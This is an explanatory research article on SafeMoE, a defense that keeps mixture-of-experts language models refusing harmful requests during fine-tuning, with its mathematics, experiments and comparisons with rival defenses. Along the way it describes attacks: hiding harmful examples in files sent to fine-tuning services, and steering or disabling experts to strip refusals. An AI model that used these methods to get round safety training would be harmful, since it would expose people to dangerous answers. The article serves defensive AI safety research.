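# SafeMoE: preserving safety routing when fine-tuning mixture-of-experts language models

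## How fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests

SafeMoE is a method for fine-tuning mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models (training finished models further on a smaller set of examples) without losing their refusals of harmful requests. Each MoE layer has many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router network that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. Kim, Song and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, posted the method in September 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published a longer version in 2026 under a new title, *SafeMoE*. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the same name for an unrelated method, which combines experts trained on harmful text to produce safe and informative answers.

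SafeMoE, a method from KAIST, builds on the finding that safety-trained models route harmful requests to particular experts, which help produce the refusal. Fine-tuning can send the same requests to other experts, so SafeMoE penalizes that change during training. For OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *SafeMoE* reports that the penalty cut the harmfulness score from 62.0 to 5.0. This score is the percentage of answers to harmful test requests that a classifier judges unsafe.

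### Inside an MoE layer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token passes through the layers as a vector, a long list of numbers. In each layer, attention first mixes in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. In a "dense" model, one feed-forward network per layer handles every token. An MoE layer replaces this network with a set of experts, each a feed-forward network with its own weights, and a router that chooses among them.

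The router is usually a single matrix. Multiplying it by the token's vector h gives one number per expert, the router scores s₁, s₂ and so on. (Kim and colleagues' own term for these raw outputs is "routing weights", which is easy to confuse with the weights inside the router.) The softmax function then turns the scores into routing probabilities, which are all positive and sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

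Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 1.79, 0.69, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 6, 2, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The layer runs the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the others. If k is 2, experts 1 and 2 run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum 0.6·E₁(h) + 0.2·E₂(h), where E₁(h) is expert 1's output for the input vector h. Some models rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to one, which would make them 0.75 and 0.25 here.

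MoE models need less computation because they skip most experts for each token. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses 8 of them per token, so only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters are active for each token. Many MoE models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores and add their output to that of the routed experts. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE has 4 shared experts alongside 60 routed ones, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 2 alongside 64.

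Fine-tuning can change how a model routes harmful requests even when the routers' weights are frozen. A router score is the product of the router's matrix and the token's vector, so a change in either can change the score. SafeMoE's main OLMoE experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. These matrices were added only to the attention blocks and had about a million parameters in total, or 0.015% of the model. The routers' weights did not change, but harmful requests still took different routes after fine-tuning because the altered attention blocks passed different vectors to the routers.

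### Harmful fine-tuning and who can defend against it

Companies that sell access to a language model may also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on them, and the customer uses the resulting private version through the company's interface. OpenAI documented such a service in 2024, and Google documented one for its Gemini models in 2025.

Harmful fine-tuning exploits this arrangement. In the attack Kim and colleagues describe, someone hides a small fraction of harmful examples in an otherwise ordinary training file and submits it through the service. The attacker never sees the model's weights but gets a version that will answer a question about building a bomb. Their practical version of the attack mixes 500 harmful examples with 5,000 from a normal task such as summarizing dialogues. Such training raised OLMoE's harmfulness score from 0 to the 62.0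 quoted above.

The company controls the training run and holds the aligned model, meaning the safety-trained model before the customer's fine-tuning begins. It can therefore add a penalty on routing changes to the training objective without the customer's cooperation. SafeMoE can't stop someone who downloads an open-weights model to remove its refusals, because that person will run the training and leave the penalty out. It can still help downloaders with honest aims, such as a hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records and wants the model to keep its refusals.

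All the published experiments nonetheless use open models, because the measurements require access to the routers, and only the owner of a closed model can see its routers. The experiments simulate a fine-tuning service, in which the researchers act as both the company and the attacker.

Kim and colleagues group earlier defenses by when they act. Some harden the model during its safety training, before fine-tuning begins. Others change the fine-tuning itself, for instance by mixing in safe examples, and others repair the model afterwards by removing or correcting harmful parameters. SafeMoE acts during fine-tuning, and Kim and colleagues say it is the first defense designed for models with routers.

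### Refusals that depend on a few experts

A change of route would matter little if all experts contributed equally to refusals. Two groups have found that they do not.

*SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) compared the experts that run on plain harmful requests, on jailbreaks (requests reworded to get past a refusal) and on benign requests. It identified a small set of experts tied to safety and divided it into two groups. The first appears to detect harmful content, since a simple classifier told harmful prompts from benign ones better using these experts' outputs than using those of random experts. The second appears to control the response, since *SAFEx* reports that disabling 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts across 48 MoE layers, lowered the refusal rate by 22%. Defenders can also use this concentration, since adjusting the weights of a small subset of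 experts made the model refuse more adversarial prompts.

These experts are safety-critical in SafeMoE's sense because harmful requests activate them in the aligned model, and the model refuses less without them. But the 22% figure limits this claim. Most refusals remained without those 12 experts, so much of the behavior must depend on other experts, attention, or some redundancy among them.

*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of routing more directly. Its method, SteerMoE, changes which experts run while the model is answering, without changing any weights. Across six models and 11 benchmarks, steering toward experts associated with safe behavior raised safety by up to 20%. Steering the other way lowered it by 41%, and by 100% when combined with existing jailbreaks. The 41% drop is more informative for SafeMoE because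 it comes from the choice of experts alone. It shows that a model can become much less safe even when all of its safety-trained weights are intact.

Neither study tested whether fine-tuning alone would route harmful requests away from the safety-critical experts. The two studies also don't imply that routers sort requests mainly by harmfulness, and other experiments suggest that routing depends much more on a request's topic than on its safety. Researchers still had to show that ordinary fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests and that this change has consequences, which requires a way to measure the change.

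### Measuring the drift

Kim and colleagues call their measure safety routing drift. Give the same harmful request x to the aligned model and to the fine-tuned one, and take the routing probabilities at the last token of the request. This is the natural place to look, since it is the first point at which the model has taken in the whole request, and the answer begins there. Write p for the aligned model's probabilities and q for the fine-tuned model's. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one to the other:

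drift(x) = KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The sum covers all the routed experts in a layer, including those the router does not select. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Each MoE layer has its own router, so each has its own drift.

Suppose the four-expert layer above belongs to the aligned model, with p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and that after fine-tuning the same request gives q = (0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1). The terms are:

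| Expert | Aligned, p | Fine-tuned, q | p · ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.659 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.183 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.407 |

The drift is about 0.41 nats, nearly all of it from the first row. If the layer runs one expert per token, the request has moved from expert 1 to expert 2. If it runs two, expert 2 now ranks first, and experts 1 and 3 tie for second. Even if expert 1 is selected, its output has a third of its former weight in the sum.

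The order of the two models matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. With the aligned model first, each logarithm is weighted by the aligned model's probability, so the drift rises most when an expert that the aligned model favored loses probability. If expert 1's probability falls further, to 0.01, and expert 2 gains the difference, then q = (0.01, 0.69, 0.2, 0.1) and the drift rises to 2.14 nats. It would grow without limit as expert 1's probability approached zero. In the reverse order, KL(q ‖ p), the same change gives only 0.95 nats, because expert 1's term is weighted by its new probability of 0.01. The reverse order is most sensitive to probability gained by experts that the aligned model hardly used. The first order is the right one for detecting whether harmful requests have stopped reaching the experts that support a refusal.

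However, the formula doesn't identify which experts are safety-critical. It treats every expert that the aligned model favored on a harmful request as worth keeping, but the router may have favored some of them because the request is about chemistry or is written in English. The formula also doesn't detect changes inside an expert, including changes inside shared experts, which run regardless of the router's choices.

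Real drifts are also far smaller than the one in the table. In OLMoE fine-tuned on dialogue summaries, the drift is at most about 0.001. Even with a drift that small, different experts may run. For example, if the eighth and ninth most probable experts in an OLMoE layer have probabilities of 0.030 and 0.029 and these are swapped, a different expert enters the top eight, but the drift is only about 0.00003 nats. However, an expert that close to the cutoff already had little weight in the output. The size of the drift alone therefore does not show how much a model's behavior will change, and experiments are needed to establish the connection to harmfulness.

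### What the two analyses establish

Kim and colleagues first measured drift and harmfulness throughout the fine-tuning of three aligned models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. One dataset was the mixture of 5,000 task examples and 500 harmful ones. The other was 5,500 benign examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers from Stanford. Harmfulness rose as drift rose in all three models on both datasets.

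The benign runs give better evidence about the role of routing. When the fine-tuning file contains harmful examples, the model may just have learned to imitate the harmful answers, and the change in routing could be incidental. Alpaca contains no such answers, yet refusals still weakened and the routing still changed. A company that screens customers' files for harmful examples would not prevent this, because it would find nothing to remove.

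Still, two quantities that both grow over a training run will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Here, both could result from fine-tuning's changes to the attention blocks, which alter the vectors that the router and the experts receive. The model might stop refusing because the vectors reaching its experts no longer resemble a harmful request, with the routing drift as a by-product. If so, holding the routing in place would not help.

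The second analysis tests whether routing drift contributes to harm. Kim and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the aligned model's routing for harmful requests and kept everything else from fine-tuning, including the changes to attention. In the ICLR slides, which plot harmfulness over 500 training steps, restoring the original routing makes the model less harmful. If drift were only a by-product, restoring the routing should have made no difference, so some of the harm comes from the change in routing.

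It is less certain how much of the increase in harmfulness after fine-tuning comes from changes in routing. The slides show the result as curves without printed values, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Restoring the routing also makes the fine-tuned model more like the aligned one, and restoring some other component might lower harmfulness as well. Restoring the original attention outputs in a few layers, for example, would help show whether other components can also recover the old behavior. SteerMoE supplies part of the missing evidence by showing that a change of experts alone can make an otherwise untouched model less safe. But Fayyaz and colleagues chose their experts for that effect, and fine-tuning for a customer's task does not aim at it.

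Restoring the original routing could in principle serve as a defense by itself. This would add a lot of computation, because the aligned model would have to run alongside the fine-tuned model on every request to supply the routing. The system would also have to recognize harmful requests first. Keeping the drift small during training avoids both requirements, so the fine-tuned model can run alone.

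## Adding the routing penalty to a fine-tuning run

SafeMoE adds two steps to an ordinary fine-tuning run. Before training, the company collects some harmful instructions and stores the aligned model's router scores on them. During training, it periodically makes a short pass over those instructions and updates the model to move its routing back toward the stored scores. SafeMoE doesn't change the customer's data or the task loss (the usual measure of how badly the model predicts the customer's answers).

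The preprint of *SafeMoE*, *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 harmful instructions from the data of SafeInstr, an earlier defense that adds safe examples to the customer's file. SafeMoE doesn't need answers to these instructions, because the penalty depends only on the routing of each instruction's last token. For OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts, the stored scores for 100 instructions are 102,400 numbers and take up well under a megabyte. The company must use the same chat format and system prompt when it stores the scores and when it trains, or the mismatch will cause part of the measured drift.

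### The loss and its temperature

The penalty is the drift defined above, averaged over instructions and MoE layers. The one addition is a temperature τ, which divides every router score before the softmax:

L_reg(w) = mean over x and l of KL( softmax(s⁽ˡ⁾(x; aligned) / τ) ‖ softmax(s⁽ˡ⁾(x; w) / τ) )

Here w stands for the current weights of the model being trained, x for a harmful instruction, and s⁽ˡ⁾ for the scores from layer l's router at the last token. The aligned scores are constants. Kim and colleagues leave τ out on the ICLR slides, which is equivalent to setting τ = 1.

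A τ below 1 pushes the scores further apart. At τ = 0.5 every score doubles, which is the same as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. In the four-expert example, the aligned probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) become (0.857, 0.095, 0.024, 0.024), and the fine-tuned probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) become (0.118, 0.735, 0.118, 0.029). The penalty rises from about 0.41 nats to 1.46.

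This increase doesn't apply to all routing changes. Suppose fine-tuning had left the probabilities for experts 1 and 2 unchanged and moved some probability from expert 4 to expert 3, giving (0.6, 0.2, 0.15, 0.05). The table compares the penalties for the two changes.

| τ | Expert 1 loses its lead | Experts 3 and 4 change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 9.16 | 0.000001 |

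As τ falls, the penalty on the first change grows and the penalty on the second all but vanishes. For drifts as small as those in OLMoE, a simple approximation shows why:

penalty ≈ Var(Δs) / (2τ²)

Δs is the change in each expert's score, and the variance weights each expert by its aligned probability at temperature τ. Lowering τ strengthens the penalty through the 1/τ² factor, but also concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring experts. At τ = 0.1, an expert with half the top expert's probability at τ = 1 gets about a thousandth of the top expert's weight. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so a very small τ may protect only the top few of them.

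Penalties of this kind usually have a coefficient that sets their weight relative to the task loss. Kim and colleagues do not use one, so τ controls both how strong the penalty is and how many experts it covers.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

Algorithm 1 in the preprint gives the training loop. Its inputs are the aligned model, the customer's data, the harmful instructions, the total number of steps T, the interval T_reg between passes, and Adam, a standard optimizer.

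- **Line 1:** Start from the aligned model's weights.
- **Line 2:** Run the aligned model once on every harmful instruction and store its router scores. It need not stay in memory after this.
- **Line 3:** Begin the loop over training steps, numbered t.
- **Lines 4 and 5:** Compute the gradient of the task loss on a batch of the customer's data and let Adam update the weights. This is an ordinary fine-tuning step.
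- **Line 6:** Check whether t is a multiple of T_reg. If it isn't, skip to line 12.
- **Lines 7 to 10:** Go through the harmful instructions in batches. For each batch, compute the gradient of L_reg at the newly updated weights and let Adam update them again.
- **Lines 11 to 13:** Keep the resulting weights and go on to the next step.

Adam follows a running average of recent gradients, and the algorithm lists a single optimizer for both task and penalty updates. If they share one average, the first penalty update in a pass still largely follows the earlier task gradients. At Adam's usual setting, the newest gradient has a weight of 10%, and after four penalty updates the penalty gradients together have 34%. Separate averages might correct the routing faster, but Kim and colleagues don't report testing this.

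### Three passes in 516 steps

The main experiments use 5,500 training examples and a batch size of 32, which makes 172 steps per epoch (one full pass through the customer's data). The default T_reg is one epoch, so a three-epoch run has 516 steps and three penalty passes. If the harmful instructions are also processed in batches of 32, each pass has four updates, and the whole run has 12 penalty updates and 516 task updates.

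Kim and colleagues don't specify whether t starts at 0 or 1, so it is unclear when the three passes happen. If t starts at 0, the passes follow the 1st, 173rd and 345th task updates. The first pass would do almost nothing, since the model has barely moved from its aligned state, and 171 task updates would follow the last pass. If t starts at 1, the passes follow the 172nd, 344th and 516th updates. The third pass would then come at the end of the run, and the harmfulness test would measure a model that had just been corrected.

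The training curves for OLMoE on dialogue summaries make this less worrying. They extend to step 500, about 155 steps after the preceding pass on either count, and harmfulness stays well below that of ordinary fine-tuning at the checkpoints after the first correction. The protection therefore lasts through most of an epoch of further training, at least on this task. Drift is also somewhat lower than in the ordinary run even before step 150. This may mean there was a pass at step 0, although a pass with almost no drift to correct should have little effect.

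Kim and colleagues first write the objective as the sum of the two losses, which would mean minimizing both at every step. They alternate between the losses instead because it takes less computation. Minimizing the sum would require a separate forward and backward computation on harmful instructions at each of the 516 steps, while alternating requires 12 such computations in total. Judging by their running times, using the sum would add more than ten minutes to a run that takes thirteen and a half.

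With alternating passes, task updates can pull the routing away for a whole epoch before the penalty corrects it. Because a penalty pass doesn't account for the task, it may also undo some of what the model has just learned. The preprint doesn't compare alternating with the summed loss, so it is not yet known how much safety or accuracy alternating loses, if any.

### What the updates can change

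LoRA modifies all four attention projections (query, key, value and output) in seven of the eight models, but only the query and value projections in OLMoE. The routers and experts stay frozen in all eight, which makes the setting easy for a defense that protects only routing.

The penalty updates train these same attention matrices. If R is the router's frozen matrix and Δh is the change in its input vector, the scores change by R·Δh, and the penalty can restrain only this product. An OLMoE router turns a vector of 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, so the vector can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without changing any score. The penalty also applies only to the last token of harmful instructions. Both facts help explain why a model can learn to summarize dialogues while its routing of harmful requests stays almost fixed. They also mean that the vectors the experts receive may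 change considerably without affecting the penalty.

### Choosing the settings

Kim and colleagues set τ to the smallest value between 0.1 and 1.3 that lowers fine-tuning accuracy, the score on the customer's task, by at most 1%. They seem to mean one percentage point, since they accept a fall from 52.0 to 51.0 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on summaries, a relative drop of 1.9%. A company can apply this rule without testing for harmful answers. On OLMoE with summaries, they tried seven values of τ across the range. Smaller values reduced harmfulness substantially, and accuracy hardly changed. These results favor starting at 0.1 and raising τ only if accuracy on the task suffers. The evidence is weaker for other models, particularly those that spread a request over many experts of similar probability.

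The default of 100 harmful instructions trades some safety for time. In tests with up to 200, more instructions made OLMoE safer, and the extra time grew roughly in proportion, from 7.5 seconds for the smallest set to 38.7 for the largest. Even the largest set added less than 5% to the run, so a company that cares about refusals has little reason to stop at 100. It isn't clear whether more instructions help because they cover more kinds of harmful request or because they add updates to each pass (seven batches of 32 for 200 instructions, against four for 100). Repeating the pass over the same 100 instructions would test whether extra updates alone improve safety.

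The interval between penalty passes is the least examined setting. Kim and colleagues tested only one pass per epoch, which makes the amount of correction depend on the size of the customer's file. Their harsher attack on larger models uses 500 examples, which makes 16 steps per epoch and 12 penalty updates for 48 task updates. A customer with 550,000 examples would train for over 17,000 steps between passes, far more than in any of the experiments. A fixed interval of about 172 steps would be closer to what the experiments support, and would keep the added time near 2% on examples of similar length.

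By default the penalty covers every MoE layer. Drift is much larger in OLMoE's upper layers. Kim and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that language models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones only after their middle layers. They tried the penalty on four groups of four layers, on the upper half, and on all 16 layers. Applying it to layers 12–15 protected much better than applying it to the lower groups, and applying it to layers 8–15 worked about as well as applying it to all 16.

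This pattern may have a more mechanical cause. A router's input depends on the attention blocks in its own layer and the layers below it, so a penalty on layers 0–3 can train only the added matrices in those four layers, while a penalty on layers 12–15 can train the matrices in all 16. The upper group would then have an advantage even if every layer mattered equally to refusals.

Kim and colleagues present the partial versions as more efficient but give no timings. The savings are probably small, because the model still has to compute its lower layers to reach the upper ones, and the gradients still have to travel back down. Using all layers is safer for a model on which nobody has repeated the layer experiment.

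Another experiment on OLMoE varied the share of harmful examples in the training file from 0 to 30%. Under ordinary fine-tuning, harmfulness rose steeply with that share, and SafeMoE prevented most of the increase. A company can therefore use SafeMoE on every file without knowing how many harmful examples it contains, at least within this range.

### Running time

Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of OLMoE on summaries took an average of 809 seconds over ten runs on one A100 GPU. SafeMoE added 17 seconds, or 2.13%. SafeInstr's extra safe examples added 16 seconds. Antidote added 6 seconds and SafeDelta added 52; both repair the model after fine-tuning. SaLoRA, which first computes a safer starting point for the LoRA matrices, added 748 seconds, nearly doubling the total.

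Adding the routing penalty to full fine-tuning, which trains every weight including those of the routers and experts, increased the time on four GPUs from 7,024 to 7,189 seconds. This is a 2.35% increase over the ordinary run. Kim and colleagues report 2.30%, which is the added time as a share of the longer run.

These figures apparently leave out the search for τ. Trying all seven values takes seven runs, or about 96 minutes of training instead of 14, plus an ordinary run to compare accuracy against. Starting at 0.1 and stopping at the first acceptable value would take less time, and on OLMoE the search might well end after one run. A company that fine-tunes on many similar files could also reuse a τ that worked before, though it would have to check accuracy on each new task.

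### Signs of a failing run

The first check is to measure the drift before any training. It should be zero apart from rounding, because LoRA's added matrices normally start with no effect on the output. If it isn't, the stored scores probably come from a different prompt format or the wrong token. For instance, in a batch of instructions of different lengths, the code may be reading the padding at the end of the shorter ones.

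During training, drift should drop after the first pass that has something to correct, around step 172 in the default run, and stay well below the ordinary run's. If it stays high, that suggests the penalty is too weak or the gradient never reaches the trainable matrices. The company should measure drift on harmful requests outside the training set, as Kim and colleagues did with JailbreakBench, a public test collection. If drift falls on the 100 training instructions but not on new ones, the model has learned to route only those 100 correctly, and the obvious remedy is a larger and more varied set. The measurements should use τ = 1 whatever the training value, because drifts computed at different temperatures aren't comparable.

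The task loss needs to be compared with that of an ordinary run without the penalty. In the published OLMoE run, the two curves almost coincide. A brief jump in the loss after a penalty pass may be harmless if the next few task updates remove it, but a gap that persists or widens from epoch to epoch means the penalty is interfering with the task. In that case, the next larger τ is the natural one to try.

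## Reading the results on eight open models

In their main test, Kim and colleagues fine-tune OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on two customer tasks: summarizing dialogues and turning questions about a database table into SQL queries. The dialogues come from SAMSum, a public collection of chat-style conversations with human-written summaries. Each training file has 5,000 task examples and 500 harmful ones.

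The fine-tuned model then answers the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories such as malware, fraud and privacy. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, rates the answers to produce the harmfulness score. For summaries, accuracy is the Rouge-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with the human-written one. For SQL, it is the percentage of queries that exactly match the reference.

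Before fine-tuning, the aligned OLMoE model scored 31.8 on summaries and gave no unsafe answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 49.3, which is why a customer would want the training, but it also raised harmfulness to 62. With SafeMoE, harmfulness was 5, and Kim and colleagues report that accuracy stayed within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning. SafeMoE's weakest result in the main test was OLMoE on SQL, where harmfulness fell only from 64 to 17, so the model would still answer about one harmful request in six.

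### Four rival defenses

The four competing methods whose running times appear above were all designed for dense models. SafeInstr adds training examples that pair harmful instructions with safe answers, so the model is trained to refuse while it learns the task. SaLoRA sets starting values for the LoRA matrices that are meant to disturb the model's safety-related features less. The other two methods repair the model after fine-tuning. Antidote removes parameters it identifies as harmful, and SafeDelta adjusts the weight changes made by fine-tuning to recover safety with a small loss of accuracy.

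The most complete comparison uses HEx-PHI, a second collection of harmful requests. The table shows harmfulness scores after fine-tuning on summaries with harmful examples mixed in.

| Model | Aligned | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeMoE | SafeDelta | SaLoRA | SafeInstr | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.3 | 79.7 | 6.3 | 21.7 | 39.3 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 8.7 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 13.3 | 24.7 |
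| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.7 | 83.0 | 3.3 | 41.0 | 64.7 | 31.0 | 68.0 |

SafeMoE has the lowest score of the five defenses on all three models, by a large margin on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite but a small one on Qwen1.5-MoE. The scores are consistent with a test of 300 requests, which would make the gap between SafeInstr's 13.3 and SafeMoE's 10.0 about ten answers, and that could be chance. SafeInstr also did well on Qwen1.5-MoE in the main test, where its JailbreakBench scores of 11 and 8 on the two tasks were the best of any rival. It takes about as long to run as SafeMoE and doesn't need access to the routers, so there is little reason to prefer SafeMoE for Qwen1.5-MoE alone. The case for SafeMoE is stronger across all three models, because it worked on each of them, while SafeInstr left OLMoE answering half the requests.

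SaLoRA, Antidote and SafeDelta each have a setting that controls their strength. Kim and colleagues tried three values of each setting and, among those that lowered accuracy by at most 1%, chose the one with the lowest harmfulness. The next table shows JailbreakBench harmfulness for OLMoE on summaries, with accuracy in parentheses and the chosen settings in bold.

| | Mildest | Middle | Strongest |
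|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA | **24 (48.9)** | 24 (48.3) | 17 (48.1) |
| Antidote | 45 (49.3) | **40 (48.7)** | 18 (48.1) |
| SafeDelta | 18 (49.0) | **13 (48.6)** | 12 (47.5) |

Antidote's result depends heavily on the accuracy limit. Its chosen setting scored 40, but the next one scored 18 and lowered accuracy by only another 0.6 points. A company willing to lose 1.2 points would find Antidote much more useful than the headline comparison suggests. However, the procedure favors the rivals in another respect, because it picks their settings by harmfulness but SafeMoE's τ by accuracy alone. None of the nine settings comes close to SafeMoE's score of 5.

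On SQL, SaLoRA reached the lowest harmfulness of these three defenses, 25, but lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. SafeMoE reached 17, which is weak by its own standard but still better than all three.

Kim and colleagues measured routing drift in OLMoE under the competing defenses and found that it remained large in the upper layers. Yet SafeDelta, one of these defenses, cut harmfulness from 62 to 13. A model can evidently recover most of its refusals while its routing stays changed, so keeping the original routing is an effective way to protect refusals but not the only one.

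### Five larger models

The second test uses gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Qwen3-30B-A3B from Alibaba, Phi-3.5-MoE from Microsoft, Llama 4 Scout from Meta and Mixtral 8x22B from Mistral. These models have between 21 and 141 billion parameters and route tokens differently. For example, Scout runs one of 16 routed experts per token, while Qwen3 runs eight of 128. The training file consists of 500 harmful examples.

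Ordinary fine-tuning on this file produced harmfulness scores between 67 and 84, compared with 2 to 8 for SafeMoE. Since there is no customer task to score, Kim and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a widely used multiple-choice exam. With SafeMoE, gpt-oss still scored about six points lower than its aligned version, but gpt-oss, Phi-3.5-MoE and Mixtral all lost more points with ordinary fine-tuning than with SafeMoE. Kim and colleagues think the penalty keeps these models from overfitting to the harmful examples.

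These results show that the method works across very different routers, but not whether it works better than the four alternatives at this size, because Kim and colleagues didn't run those on the larger models. They call fine-tuning on this short file the "strong" attack, and the file is certainly more harmful than the one in the main test. But because the penalty is applied once per epoch, the shorter file also gives the larger models about ten times as much correction per training step. It is unclear how they would do on a long file with a few harmful examples hidden in it.

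### When every weight can change

In the experiments above, LoRA left the routers and experts frozen. Kim and colleagues also ran one test of full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, on OLMoE with summaries.

| | Accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 31.8 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.4 | 58 |
| Full fine-tuning with SafeMoE | 51.0 | 2 |

Fine-tuning on harmful examples is a more demanding test of SafeMoE, because the examples could retrain the safety-critical experts themselves. Sending harmful requests to those experts would then no longer help. That did not happen, which Kim and colleagues take as further evidence that routing is central to refusals.

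Another possible explanation is that the penalty updates restore more of the aligned model than its routing, because in full fine-tuning they can also change every weight that affects a router's input, including the experts in lower layers. Measuring how much fine-tuning changes the experts' outputs, with and without the penalty, would help distinguish between the two explanations. The result also comes from one model and one task.

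### Experts that gain probability

Kim and colleagues found that SafeMoE goes beyond its intended effect of restoring the original routing. After fine-tuning with the penalty, the experts ranked highest for harmful requests had higher probabilities than in the aligned model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give these experts larger scores instead of reproducing the original ones.

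A low temperature could produce this effect. Take the four-expert layer from earlier, where the aligned model gives expert 1 a probability of 0.6. Suppose that probability rises to 0.8 or falls to 0.4, and the other three experts keep their proportions. The penalties in nats are:

| Expert 1's probability | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.00015 |
| Falls to 0.4 | 0.081 | 0.055 |

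The penalty is about the same for both changes at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 it is over 300 times larger for the fall than for the rise. An update that restores expert 1's lost probability can then overshoot, and the penalty does almost nothing to correct it.

Kim and colleagues say the extra probability may explain why some models came out slightly safer than their aligned versions. On HEx-PHI, DeepSeek-V2-Lite went from 5.7 before fine-tuning to 3.3 with SafeMoE, or from about 17 unsafe answers to 10. This difference is small enough that it may be due to chance. Kim and colleagues identify the safety-critical experts in this analysis by rank alone and don't test whether disabling them reduces refusals, so some of them may have little to do with refusing.

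### Sampling error and repeated runs

A JailbreakBench score of 5 means five unsafe answers out of 100. The 95% interval for that score is about 2 to 11, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard way of estimating the uncertainty in a percentage. The table gives the intervals for other OLMoE scores.

| Unsafe answers out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 (aligned model) | 0 to 4 |
| 5 (SafeMoE, summaries) | 2 to 11 |
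| 13 (SafeDelta, summaries) | 8 to 21 |
| 17 (SafeMoE, SQL) | 11 to 26 |
| 62 (ordinary fine-tuning, summaries) | 52 to 71 |

Sampling error can't explain the fall from 62 to 5, but it might explain the gap between SafeMoE and SafeDelta. Both models answered the same 100 requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how far their failures overlap. If SafeDelta's model failed on all five requests that SafeMoE's model failed on, McNemar's test (a test for paired results) gives a p-value of about 0.008. If none of the failures overlap, it gives about 0.10. On HEx-PHI, the gap for OLMoE is too large for sampling error to explain, with about 19 unsafe answers for SafeMoE and 65 for SafeDelta.

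The intervals cover only the choice of test requests. They leave out variation between training runs, though a second run with the examples in a different order would produce a somewhat different model. Kim and colleagues averaged the running time of ordinary fine-tuning over ten trials but give each harmfulness score as a single figure with no measure of spread. Some results suggest that the noise is appreciable, so differences of a few points between methods mean little. For example, as Antidote's strength increased on SQL, harmfulness fell from 44 to 36 and then rose to 40.

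### A single judge

All the harmfulness scores depend on Llama Guard 4. In the first set of Meta's own test results on its model card, which NVIDIA hosts, the classifier caught 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. That false-alarm rate can't apply to plain refusals, or the aligned OLMoE would have scored around 11 instead of 0. Missed unsafe answers are a bigger concern. If Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the unsafe answers here and raised no false alarms, the true scores would be about 90 for ordinary fine-tuning and 7 for SafeMoE.

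The comparison between the two would still hold after that correction if the classifier misses the same share of unsafe answers from both models. It may not, because a partly protected model might give vaguer or half-compliant answers, which are harder to classify. The miss rate also varies with the material. *HyperSafe* (2026), which presents a competing safety method, reports that Llama Guard 4 missed 6.7% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI but 53.6% of those in BeaverTails, another public collection. Those figures are for classifying requests, though, while SafeMoE's scores depend on classifying answers.

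A classifier's categories also affect which harmful answers it catches. Disinformation is one of JailbreakBench's ten categories, but Llama Guard 4 has only narrower related categories, such as defamation and false information about voting procedures. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automated judges on identical answers. One of them, OpenAI's moderation classifier, has no misinformation category, and 23 of the 35 harmful answers it missed were responses to misinformation requests.

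The same comparison indicates roughly how much the choice of judge could change SafeMoE's scores. On a weak attack, with a 4% to 5% success rate according to human labels, the eight judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. On a much stronger attack, all eight gave far higher rates. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting results from more than one judge. For SafeMoE, a second judge would be unlikely to reverse the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, but it could easily change the order of defenses that score 5, 8 or 11.

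The second judge also needs checking. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier detected 97% of the harmful answers, while three small general-purpose language models detected between 6% and 65%.

Meta built Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, one of the tested models, by removing the routers and routed experts, keeping the shared expert, and training the result as a classifier. The two may share some blind spots, which is a reason to trust Scout's score a little less than the others.

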